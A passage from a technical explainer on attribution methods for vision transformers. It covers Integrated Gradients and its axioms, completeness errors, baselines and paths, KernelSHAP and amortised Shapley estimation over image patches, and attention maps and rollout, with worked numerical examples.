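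Integrated Gradients satisfies all of them. The plain gradient fails sensitivity, because it can be zero when the output is saturated. Linearity is useful in a classifier because the map for "goldfinch score minus canary score" is the difference between the two classes' maps, provided the scores are logits, the numbers before the final softmax. Implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only derivatives of the function from input to target, so both ways of writing g give (0.5, 0.5).

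"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies these conditions. It argued first that path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from baseline to image, are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and second that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Both steps turned out to have counterexamples.

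Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the problem in the first step, which Sundararajan and colleagues had taken from a cost-sharing theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. In that setting, a higher demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. But a class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so an attribution method has to allow negative scores, and this also allows paths that double back.

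For the function x₁·x₂, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) could go once around the unit square before it stops: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1). The product rises by 1 on each of the two moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which adds 2 to the score of x₂, and falls by 1 on the move from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which subtracts 1 from the score of x₁. The scores (−1, 2) sum to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁ gets a negative score even though moving it from 0 to 1 never lowers the product. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity: if moving any input from its baseline value towards its final value never lowers the target, no score may be negative. This leaves methods that follow paths without doubling back, and averages of those methods.

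Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas gave counterexamples to the second step. Their paths from the baseline to the image are straight when two input variables have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, and bend otherwise. Symmetry preservation applies only to the equal case, so it can't rule out the bending. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore looked for other conditions and proved that, for each of the following sets of conditions, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies it.

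| Set of conditions | What the less familiar condition requires |
|---|---|
| One path that never doubles back, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Changing an input's units, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the target depends only on the sum of the inputs, scores with a zero baseline are proportional to input values |
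| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (for smooth functions) | If the target's slope for one input is everywhere at least as large as for another, so is its score per unit of change |
| Credit by exponent in products, continuity (for smooth functions) | Scores for better and better polynomial approximations approach the scores for the function itself |

These results correct the mathematics, but they are persuasive only if one accepts the conditions. Affine scale invariance seems reasonable for images, since the map should not depend on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Proportionality is harder to justify. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks more sensible for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a network, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best.

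### Running it on a vision transformer

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 16-pixel patches, the procedure is:

1. Choose a target and a baseline, and apply the same preprocessing to the baseline as to the image, because a black pixel may not be zero afterwards.
2. Build the inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m.
3. Run the network forward and backward on each of them and record the derivative of the target with respect to all 150,528 pixel values.
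4. Average the m gradients and multiply the result by x − x′, entry by entry.
5. Add the 768 signed products in each patch to get its score.

The next step is to add the 196 patch scores and compare the total with T(x) − T(x′), which takes one more forward run for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of this difference, and they recommend more steps if it is further off. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

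With a zero baseline and m = 1, the procedure is Input×Gradient. On f, the scores of x₁ and x₂ are each 3(m + 1)/m, which is 6 for one step and 3.06 for fifty. With fifty steps, the total is 7.12 instead of 7. Sampling at the middle of each step, (k − ½)/m, would give exactly 3 for each score, because the derivatives of f change at a constant rate along the line.

If the total is wrong, the sum has not converged. A correct total is weaker evidence that it has, because errors in individual scores can cancel. Checking the total also does not test whether the baseline or the path was a good choice.

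Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 50 forward and 50 backward runs, while leave-one-out takes 196 extra forward runs. For patch scores, Integrated Gradients therefore saves a modest amount of computation, and with 300 steps it saves none. It saves much more for pixel scores, because leave-one-out would need a run for each pixel.

The signed sum in the last step can hide detail. On the network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them. If a patch covered a whole lesion, the positive and negative scores would partly cancel.

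### Baselines and paths

With a black baseline, black pixels also receive zero attribution here, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them regardless of the number of steps in the sum. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies a blackbird.

One remedy is to average the results for a black and a white baseline, since no pixel value matches both. Others use blurred copies, random noise or a sample of training images, arguing that an all-black image is unlike anything in the training data. These proposals date from 2022 or earlier. When results are averaged over several baselines, the scores sum to T(x) minus the average of T over those baselines, so the completeness check still works.

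Averaging over baselines also changes how the total is split among the inputs, even when the target is zero at every baseline. The function f is zero at both (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0). From (2, 0, 0), the scores are (0, 6, 1) because x₁ doesn't change along the path. The average over the two baselines is (1.5, 4.5, 1). The advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero output therefore doesn't determine the split.

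The path is a separate choice. If x₁ follows 2α² instead of 2α, while the other inputs move as before, x₁ lags behind x₂ and receives more of the credit, which gives scores of (4, 2, 1). The earlier splits (6, 0, 1) and (0, 6, 1) come from paths that change the inputs one at a time.

Even the straight line from baseline to photograph passes through inputs unlike those the network was trained on. Steps near a black baseline are almost black images, and their gradients count as much as those near the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that such unfamiliar inputs could distort Shapley methods, which evaluate mixtures of image and baseline. The same objection applies to Integrated Gradients, though a dimmed photograph is arguably less strange than one with many patches missing.

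Lundstrom and colleagues describe two attempts to choose better paths. One steers the path to reduce the gradient noise that accumulates along it. The other starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so it needs no separate baseline image. The attributions still depend on the path in both cases, and in a cleaner-looking map, credit may have shifted away from pixels that the network used.

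Small changes to the image can also shift attribution from one input to another. For max(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, the scores are (1, 0) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1), although the output is 1 in both cases. At (1, 1) the method is undefined because the function has no derivative anywhere along the path from the baseline. A ViT with GELU activations is smooth, but its scores can still change steeply.

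Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) show in *Robust Attribution Regularization* that an image classifier's attribution map can change greatly even when its prediction doesn't. They altered a photograph of a windflower with an attack designed to have this effect. The network still named the flower correctly, but the maps from before and after the attack shared only 0.1% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. For networks trained with a penalty on changes in their Integrated Gradients, the overlap was about 60%. This was a deliberate attack on one picture, so it doesn't measure how much ordinary camera noise matters.

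### How large the numerical error gets

Mehri and colleagues, whose LibraGrad repairs hold parts of the backward pass constant, also checked how well various attributions add up in practice. They took the logit of the predicted class for 100 ImageNet photographs and computed the completeness error

CE = |T(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ|

Integrated Gradients used 50 steps and a zero baseline, and the sum of its attributions was compared with T(x) − T(0). DecompX, which follows each token's contributions forward through the layers, ran without bias terms. AliLRP and AttnLRP are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. Lower numbers in the table are better. The table omits FullGrad with the LibraGrad repairs because its error rounded to 0.0 on all seven models.

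| Method | ViT-L | EVA2-S | BEiT2-L | FlexiViT-L | SigLIP-L | CLIP-H | DeiT3-H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 8.5 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Input×Gradient | 13.6 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| FullGrad | 11.4 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 19.8 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| AttnLRP | 11.0 | 2.2 | 38.2 | 4.3 | 30.4 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 13.6 |
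| DecompX | 11.3 | 911.2 | 199.2 | 5.5 | 242.1 | 16.7 | 7.7 | 199.1 |
| AliLRP | 29.5 | 1233.1 | 139.4 | 7.8 | 69.0 | 15.4 | 18.1 | 216.1 |

Integrated Gradients should in theory have zero error, so an average error of 6.2 is poor. It improves on Input×Gradient by only about a quarter, and on CLIP-H it is much worse. The errors are in logit units, so models with larger logits can have larger errors for the same percentage discrepancy.

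Mehri and colleagues trace the failure to LayerNorm and argue that a fixed number of steps can't avoid it. Consider a LayerNorm by itself, with a zero baseline and an input x whose variance is 1. At αx, its output is

αyᵢ/√(α² + ε)

where yᵢ is the entry with the mean subtracted and ε is the tiny constant in the denominator. Because LayerNorm removes the scale of its input, the output is almost the same for every α except those very close to zero. With ε = 0.000001, it has reached 99.9% of its final value by α = 0.02, the first of 50 sample points. Almost the whole rise happens before the first measurement, and the slopes at the sample points are tiny. The 50-step sum recovers about 0.3% of the change. With 1,000 steps, it still recovers only about half.

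Their proof shows that, for any fixed number of steps, the computed scores approach zero as ε does. For a given ε, enough steps will give the right total, and fewer are needed if more of them are placed near the baseline. The proof also covers only a lone LayerNorm and a zero baseline. In a whole ViT, dimming the pixels leaves the position vectors unchanged, so the tokens that enter the first LayerNorm don't shrink to zero and the output can rise more gradually. Integrating over the token embeddings instead of the pixels shrinks the position vectors too, so the first LayerNorm then meets the proof's conditions. The proof therefore shows how this kind of error can arise, but not that the errors in the table are unavoidable. Repeating the measurement with several hundred steps would show how much of the 6.2 comes from using only 50.

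The table is also a doubtful test of LRP, because the error formula sums only the scores of the input features. FullGrad includes the bias terms by definition, and its repaired version reaches zero error only with them. Integrated Gradients gives biases no separate scores, but subtracting T(0) removes what they produce at the baseline. Depending on the rule, LRP can assign part of the relevance to the biases. The total is then conserved, but the input scores sum to less than the target's value, and the difference is included in the error. Unless the bias relevance is added back, AttnLRP's 13.6 could reflect lost relevance, relevance held by biases, or both.

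AttnLRP's errors also vary widely between models, which the average doesn't show. They are above 30 on BEiT2-L and SigLIP-L, but average 5.3 on the other five models, compared with 6.4 for Integrated Gradients. A fairer comparison would check each method against the total it is supposed to preserve.

### Extending the integral to a hidden layer

The same integral can score units inside the network. As the input moves along the line from baseline to image, the activations of a hidden layer h trace out a curve from h(x′) to h(x). Chen and colleagues use this curve as the path of integration. The score of hidden unit l is

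IG(hₗ) = ∫₀¹ ∂T/∂hₗ · (dhₗ/dα) dα

where the chain rule gives

dhₗ/dα = Σⱼ ∂hₗ/∂xⱼ · (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

The first factor is how strongly the target responds to the unit, and the second is how fast the unit changes along the way. In practice, one can record the activations at every step and skip the derivatives with respect to the pixels:

IG(hₗ) ≈ Σₖ (∂T/∂hₗ at step k) · (hₗ at step k − hₗ at step k − 1)

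Suppose that, in computing f, one hidden unit p computes x₁·x₂ and another passes x₃ on unchanged. Along the line, p = 6α² rises from 0 to 6, and the output changes one for one with p, so p gets an attribution of 6. The other unit gets 1. At the input, the integral divides the 6 between x₁ and x₂.

The curve contains only activations that the network computes for actual inputs, even if some of those inputs are nearly black. A straight line between h(x′) and h(x) is also possible, but its middle points may be combinations of activations that no image produces.

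The hidden scores sum to T(x) − T(x′) only if all of the input's effect on the target passes through the scored units. In a ViT, the full set of tokens between two layers, including the class token, meets this condition. The outputs of a single attention step do not, because the residual connection carries information around them. The patch tokens alone do not either, because their scores omit whatever the class token has already collected.

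## Shapley values and KernelSHAP over image patches

When we add the inputs of f = x₁·x₂ + x₃ to the baseline one at a time, all the credit for the product goes to whichever factor we add second. The Shapley value removes this dependence on order by averaging over all orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a group's profit among its members. Computing it for an image requires no gradients, only the target's value with various sets of patches removed. The number of such sets is enormous, so people estimate Shapley values from a sample of them, often with KernelSHAP.

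### An average over orders

Let v(S) be the target's value when only the patches in the set S are present. The Shapley value of patch i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out patch i. The second bracket is the effect of adding patch i to S. The first is the fraction of all N! orders in which exactly the patches of S come before i.

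In f, whichever of x₁ and x₂ comes second adds 6, and the other adds nothing. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 3. x₃ always adds 1, so the scores are (3, 3, 1). In g = min(1, x₁ + x₂), whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, list four properties and note that only the Shapley value has all four. Efficiency is another name for completeness. Null player is the dummy condition (a patch that never changes v gets zero), and additivity is linearity for the sum of two targets. Symmetry requires equal scores for two patches that have the same effect on every set. Leave-one-out has all of these except efficiency. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the same rule from a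 different condition, which they call consistency. If a model changes so that a patch's effect grows or stays the same for every set of other patches, the patch's score must not fall.

### Where Shapley values and Integrated Gradients part

Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as the Shapley value on both toy functions. The two methods must agree on g because its inputs are interchangeable, and any complete method that treats them alike gives each half the credit. They agree on f because Integrated Gradients divides a product's credit in proportion to the exponents, which are both 1. The Shapley value depends only on which factors are present, and a product with a zero baseline is zero if any factor is absent, so each factor gets equal credit whatever its exponent.

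The two methods differ on these functions, all with a zero baseline:

| Function | Output | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁²·x₂ at (2, 3) | 12 | (8, 4) | (6, 6) |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.99) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |

The first row also shows that Integrated Gradients violates consistency. Both x₁²·x₂ and 2·x₁·x₂ equal 12 at (2, 3), and removing inputs has the same effects on both, so a consistent method must give them the same attributions. Integrated Gradients gives (8, 4) for x₁²·x₂ and (6, 6) for 2·x₁·x₂.

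In the last row, swapping the two input values changes each Shapley value by 0.01, while Integrated Gradients moves all the credit from one input to the other. The Shapley value changes less here because it doesn't depend on how the function behaves between the baseline and the input. But it relies entirely on images with patches missing.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression gives the same scores as the average over orders. KernelSHAP uses this regression on a sample of subsets:

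1. Run the network on the full image and on the image with every patch removed, to get v(all) and v(∅).
2. Draw a subset S of the patches at random.
3. Remove the patches outside S and run the network to get v(S).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Find the scores a₁, …, a_N whose sum over the patches in S comes closest to v(S) − v(∅), in squared error, across the sampled subsets. The scores must add up to v(all) − v(∅).

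The weight of a subset with s patches is the Shapley kernel:

π(s) = (N − 1) / [C(N, s) · s · (N − s)]

Here C(N, s) is the number of subsets of size s. If we run the network on every subset, we multiply each subset's squared error by π(s) in the fit. We can instead sample subsets with probability proportional to π(s) and weight their errors equally. The weight is infinite at s = 0 and s = N, so the fit must be exact there, which fixes the sum of the attributions.

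With three inputs, π(1) and π(2) are both 2/6, so all six subsets between the two ends count equally. The fit for f looks like this:

| Inputs present | Output of f | Sum of fitted scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| all | 7 | 7 | 0 |

To check it, note that x₁ and x₂ play the same role in the outputs, so they must get the same score a. The total of 7 then leaves 7 − 2a for x₃. The squared errors of the six middle rows sum to

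2a² + 2(2a − 6)² + 2(a − 6)²

The derivative is 24a − 72, which is zero at a = 3, so the scores are (3, 3, 1), as before. The four errors of −3 remain because one score per input cannot represent the interaction between x₁ and x₂. These errors also make a small sample unreliable. If we draw only {x₁} and {x₁, x₃}, the regression fits both exactly but returns the scores (0, 6, 1).

### What a budget buys for 196 patches

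A ViT input with 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶ possible patch subsets, about 10⁵⁹. KernelSHAP's regression needs at least 195 different subsets to have a unique solution, and far more to have an accurate one.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, measured how many network runs KernelSHAP needs by applying it to ViT-Base on 100 photographs until the estimates converged. Each image took between 300,000 and 1,200,000 runs, or 30 minutes to 2 hours, even with a more efficient form of sampling. Estimates with a correlation of nearly 0.8 to the converged values took about 120,000 runs with ordinary sampling and 40,000 with the efficient form.

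Budgets of hundreds or a few thousand subsets are much more common. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, ran KernelSHAP twice with 500 subsets on a ViT with larger patches, only 49 per image. They compared the ten highest-scoring patches from each run by dividing the number in both lists by the number in either. The average over ten datasets was 0.211, or three to four shared patches out of ten, whereas two random lists would share about two on average. Comparing a 500-subset run with a 1,000-subset run raised the figure only to 0.233, though the 500-subset run was itself noisy.

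The same budget per input can work well on other data. Musco and Witter tested KernelSHAP on tree-based models of tabular data, for which exact Shapley values are available. With ten evaluations per input, about the same ratio as 500 for 49 patches, the optimised version in the SHAP library had a median relative squared error of 1.6% on the hardest of eight datasets. Their analysis may explain the difference. The estimation error grows with the part of v that the best additive fit misses, and a ViT's patches probably interact more than a table's columns do. However, the two measures of error aren't directly comparable, and a list of top patches can change a lot if many patches have similar scores.

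Users often group patches to reduce the number of subsets. *Explaining a Vision Transformer*, an example in the documentation of the shapiq software library, divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid, which has 512 subsets, and samples 50 of them. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses a 4 × 4 grid, which has 65,536 subsets. That is few enough to compute the exact values and check estimates against them.

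Grouping patches loses detail and can change the credit for patches outside the group. The product x₁·x₂·x₃ equals 24 at (2, 3, 4), and its Shapley values are (8, 8, 8). If x₂ and x₃ form one group, x₁ gets 12 and the group gets 12, instead of the 16 that x₂ and x₃ get in total when treated separately. A patch's score therefore depends partly on how the user divides the rest of the image.

### Choosing better subsets

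For efficiency, Covert and colleagues used paired sampling, which also includes the complement of each subset drawn, meaning all the other patches. In our example, f outputs 0 for the subset {x₁}, which alone would give a₁ = 0. It outputs 1 for the complement {x₂, x₃}, and since the total is 7, this would give a₁ = 6. The least-squares fit gives 3, the correct value. The pair {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} gives a₃ = 1, and the total then fixes a₂ at 3, so two pairs are enough to recover all three Shapley values exactly.

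*PolySHAP* (2026) explains why paired sampling works beyond toy examples. It proves that KernelSHAP with paired sampling returns the same scores as a regression that also fits a term for every pair of inputs. The scores are exact if no interaction involves more than two inputs and the sample is large enough to determine the fit. A ViT has interactions among more than two inputs, so paired sampling reduces the sampling error but doesn't eliminate it. In Musco and Witter's experiments, paired sampling cut the error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size.

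Musco and Witter also changed how often each subset size is drawn. The Shapley kernel favours very small and very large subsets. For 196 patches, about one draw in six contains either a single patch or all patches but one. Their method, Leverage SHAP, gives every size the same chance, so such draws make up about 1% of the sample. It also avoids drawing the same subset twice. On average, its error was half that of the SHAP library's version. Musco and Witter prove that a number of runs proportional to N·log N, plus a term that depends on the desired precision, brings the squared error of the fit close to the minimum with high probability. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so we can't use it to tell whether 1,000 runs are enough for 196 patches.

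These schemes all fix their sampling rule before the first run and treat all patches alike. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses subsets using earlier results. It fits a statistical model that predicts v for untried subsets and estimates the uncertainty of those predictions, then picks the pair of complementary subsets expected to be most informative about the Shapley values. The Shapley values depend only on the difference between v(S) and v(complement of S), so the model fits half that difference as a single number for each pair, which halves its training data. This and other savings cut the overhead of an earlier adaptive method by a factor of up to 1,634.

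Choosing subsets adaptively still takes time that could go to extra model runs. Rundel and colleagues found that, at equal total time, adaptive methods did better on average than non-adaptive ones when each run took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs were enough. Covert and colleagues' timings for ViT-Base work out to roughly 4 to 6 milliseconds per run on a 2018 graphics card. For a model that fast, drawing more subsets may be a better use of the time.

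### Ways of removing a patch

To define the function v, we have to decide what happens to the removed patches. The oldest option is to paint them black, grey or the average colour. Their tokens then stay in the sequence with their position vectors, and the other tokens still attend to them. We can also replace the removed patches with patches from other images, or set their token vectors to zero.

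A transformer also allows patches to be truly removed, because attention works with any number of tokens. We can leave the tokens out, or keep them and mask the attention. Masking sets every attention score for a removed patch to minus infinity before the softmax, so the patch's weight becomes zero and the other weights still sum to 1. If every layer does this, the class score is the same as if the tokens had been left out. Masking also lets images with different numbers of removed patches run in one batch. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax gives a different result, because the remaining weights then sum to less than 1.

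Each way of removing patches defines a different v and therefore different correct Shapley values. A patch that is already black gets zero under black fill but can get credit under masking, because masking removes its token. The sum of the Shapley values also changes, since v(∅) is the score of a black image under black fill and the score of a lone class token under masking.

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction over all the images that could surround the visible patches. They treat filling in an average value as an approximation to this average, justified if the patches are independent and the model is linear, but neighbouring patches of a photograph aren't independent.

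Averaging can, however, give credit to an input that the network ignores. Suppose the target is x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, with both 0 or both 1 equally often. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are (1, 0). With averaging, v(∅) is 0.5, and knowing either input raises v to 1, so the values are (0.25, 0.25). The second input gets half the credit because it reveals the first. The null-player property doesn't prevent this, since it applies to v and not to the network.

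Covert and colleagues compared several ways of removing randomly chosen patches by measuring how far the class probabilities moved from those for the full image. Most methods changed the probabilities little when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but with more missing, the unmodified classifier's predictions drifted away from those for the full image. About three in five of the subsets that KernelSHAP draws for 196 patches are missing more than a quarter of them.

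The remedy was to fine-tune a copy of the classifier, called a surrogate, to reproduce the original's full-image predictions from random subsets of patches. With this training, masking and zeroed pixels performed about equally well, and better than everything else. This is partly because the test measures what the training optimised.

The ideal surrogate outputs the average in Lundberg and Lee's definition, so it too can credit patches that the classifier ignores. Covert and colleagues' maps often highlighted background, such as the face of a man holding a tench (a fish), and they take this as a sign that the classifier relies on such cues. But the surrogate learns to predict "tench" when it receives the face without the fish, and would do so even if the original classifier used only the fish.

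### Training a network to predict the scores

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from scratch for every image. Covert and colleagues instead trained a second ViT, the explainer, to estimate the Shapley values of all patches for all classes in one forward pass. Methods like theirs, ViT Shapley, are called amortised because they spread the computation over many images.

The explainer starts as a copy of the surrogate, with one more attention block and three more fully connected layers. Training uses KernelSHAP's own regression error as the loss:

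L = E[(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ)²]

At each training step, the explainer outputs scores φᵢ for an image, which are all shifted by the same amount so that they sum to the required total. The surrogate computes v for 32 subsets of patches, sampled in complementary pairs from the Shapley kernel. Training needs no true Shapley values because they are the scores that minimise the loss. Covert and colleagues prove that the average distance between the explainer's scores and the true values is at most √(2H·(L − L*)), where L is the explainer's loss, L* is the lowest possible loss and H is about 5.9 for 196 patches. L* is unknown in practice, so the bound justifies training on this loss but can't be used to calculate how accurate the resulting scores are.

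Training the explainer took 19 hours on two graphics cards for ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and 60 hours for the MURA X-rays. Each explanation then takes 10 milliseconds. KernelSHAP would need about four minutes to reach the same accuracy on one photograph, so training the ImageNette explainer saves time overall after roughly 300 images, not counting the time to fine-tune the surrogate.

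The next table gives the average class probability as patches are removed from highest score to lowest (lower is better) and as they are added in the same order (higher is better). RISE scores each patch by the average class probability over random subsets that contain it. The times cover all ten ImageNette classes.

| Method | Insertion, ImageNette | Deletion, ImageNette | Deletion, MURA | Time per image (ms) |
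|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.694 | 810 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.796 | 1,237 |
| An LRP method for transformers | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.551 | 1,551 |
| RISE, 2,000 subsets | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.573 | 8,213 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.307 | 10 |

ViT Shapley leads in every column. Of the other methods Covert and colleagues timed, only those that read off attention weights, which the table leaves out, are about as fast. The score comparison favours ViT Shapley because the surrogate that supplied its training signal is also used in the test. The test also masks attention, whereas the leave-one-out and RISE scores were computed by blacking out pixels. ViT Shapley still led when a separately trained network replaced the surrogate in the test, so the shared surrogate doesn't explain the whole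 lead. On a subset of 100 photographs, KernelSHAP run to convergence scored 0.589 for deletion, which suggests that the explainer's remaining errors matter.

A new classifier normally needs a new explainer. Yoshikawa and colleagues tried to avoid this by transferring the ability to explain from one network to another. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, which scores a class by comparing the class token with a text vector for the class name. The same comparison on each patch token gives a score per patch. The text vectors stay frozen, so models for different sets of classes have matching weights that can be added and subtracted.

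They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet twice, once on labels alone and once on labels together with KernelSHAP maps from 500 subsets per image. The difference between the two sets of weights is what they call the explainability vector. For a classifier fine-tuned on another dataset, such as traffic signs or satellite photographs, the new weights are

θ = θ_CLIP + (θ_target − θ_CLIP) + 0.7 · (θ_labels+maps − θ_labels)

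No maps from the new dataset are necessary. Averaged over ten datasets, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with KernelSHAP | Overlap of top ten patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier before the addition | 0.890 | −0.145 | 0.076 |
| After the addition | 0.886 | 0.200 | 0.279 |
| Trained on maps from the new dataset | 0.909 | 0.242 | 0.328 |

The overlap of 0.279 is higher than the 0.211 overlap between two KernelSHAP runs. Yoshikawa and colleagues suggest that training on many noisy maps averages out the noise. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

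Another control retrained the vector after shuffling the maps among the ImageNet images, so that maps and images no longer matched. The retrained vector still produced 96% of the gain in rank correlation and 57% of the gain in picking the single top patch. A network can learn little more from shuffled maps than the average map, for instance that central patches tend to matter, so most of the gain in rank correlation may come from such a general pattern.

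They also masked patches in order of score and measured the effect on the model's own predictions. The transferred scores matched or beat KernelSHAP with 500 subsets in 36 of 40 comparisons, and beat random scores in all 40. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, although KernelSHAP with only 500 subsets is a weak baseline. The addition also alters the classifier, so the scores explain the altered network. For a deployed model that can't be changed, Yoshikawa and colleagues still recommend a method such as KernelSHAP.

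## Attention maps as attributions

A vision transformer computes attention weights every time it runs, so using them as attribution scores requires no gradients or extra runs. The simplest attention map averages the class token's last-layer weights over the heads and overlays the 196 patch weights on the image. It appears in results tables as raw attention, or RawAtt. The weights look like an attribution because they are positive and, counting the class token's weight on itself, sum to 1. Attention is also the only step that moves information between tokens, so a weight of 0.3 on a patch seems to mean that 30% of what the class token received came from that patch.

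### What the weights leave out

This reading fails even on f = x₁·x₂ + x₃, where x₁ is the attention weight and x₂ the value it multiplies. At (2, 3, 1), an attention map gives x₂ a score of 2, the attention weight, and would give it the same score if x₂ were 0 and the product added nothing. The residual input x₃ gets no score because it isn't part of the attention matrix. The function g has no attention weights, so the methods in this section don't apply to it.

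You et al. cite an earlier finding that transformers can perform surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns instead of learned ones. In such a network, the values and the later layers must capture most of the differences between inputs.

The map also leaves out the MLPs and the classifier. The attention weights don't depend on which class we want to explain, so a photograph of an elephant and a zebra gets the same map for both animals.

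Softmax weights are never negative either, so a patch that lowers the class score can look like evidence for the class. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the input with the largest absolute score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction implied by the score's sign. The table gives the share of cases in which it moved the wrong way.

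| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News articles | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In the image task, removing the most attended region raised the model's confidence 40% of the time. The size of the gradient helps even without its sign, probably because it shifts the top score to inputs that matter more, which usually support the prediction. None of the models was a ViT classifier, so the exact rates may not apply to ViTs. Liu and colleagues also found that raw attention could do well on standard removal tests despite these errors. Those tests remove many inputs at once, which hides a mistake about the top-scoring one.

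### Attention rollout

Raw attention in the last layer has another problem, which is that the tokens it points to have already mixed. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Ignoring the value maps, an attention step with its residual connection turns the tokens z into z + Az = (A + I)z, where A is the attention matrix averaged over heads and I is the identity matrix. Abnar and Zuidema halve this so that each row sums to 1 again, and multiply the matrices of all L layers, with later layers on the left:

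Â = 0.5·A + 0.5·I

Rollout = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · Â⁽²⁾ · Â⁽¹⁾

The class token's row of the product gives the patch scores. Some papers skip the halving, which multiplies every score by 2ᴸ and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Our example network has two layers, one head and three tokens: the class token and two patches. Each row below lists how much one token receives from the class token, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order. In layer 2 we need only the class token's row, because the classifier uses no other token.

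| Receiving token | Attention weights | After adding the residual and halving |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Layer 1, patch 1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.55, 0.4) |
| Layer 1, patch 2 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) |
| Layer 2, class token | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |

Content from patch 2 can reach the final class token by three routes. It can enter the class token in layer 1 and stay there (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06), pass through patch 1's token (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12), or remain in its own token until layer 2 (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). The total is 0.27. For patch 1, the total is 0.06 + 0.165 + 0.005 = 0.23, and the remaining 0.50 comes from the class token itself. Raw attention in layer 2 ranks patch 1 first, 0.6 to 0.2, but rollout ranks patch 2 slightly higher because patch 1's token received so much content from patch 2 in layer 1.

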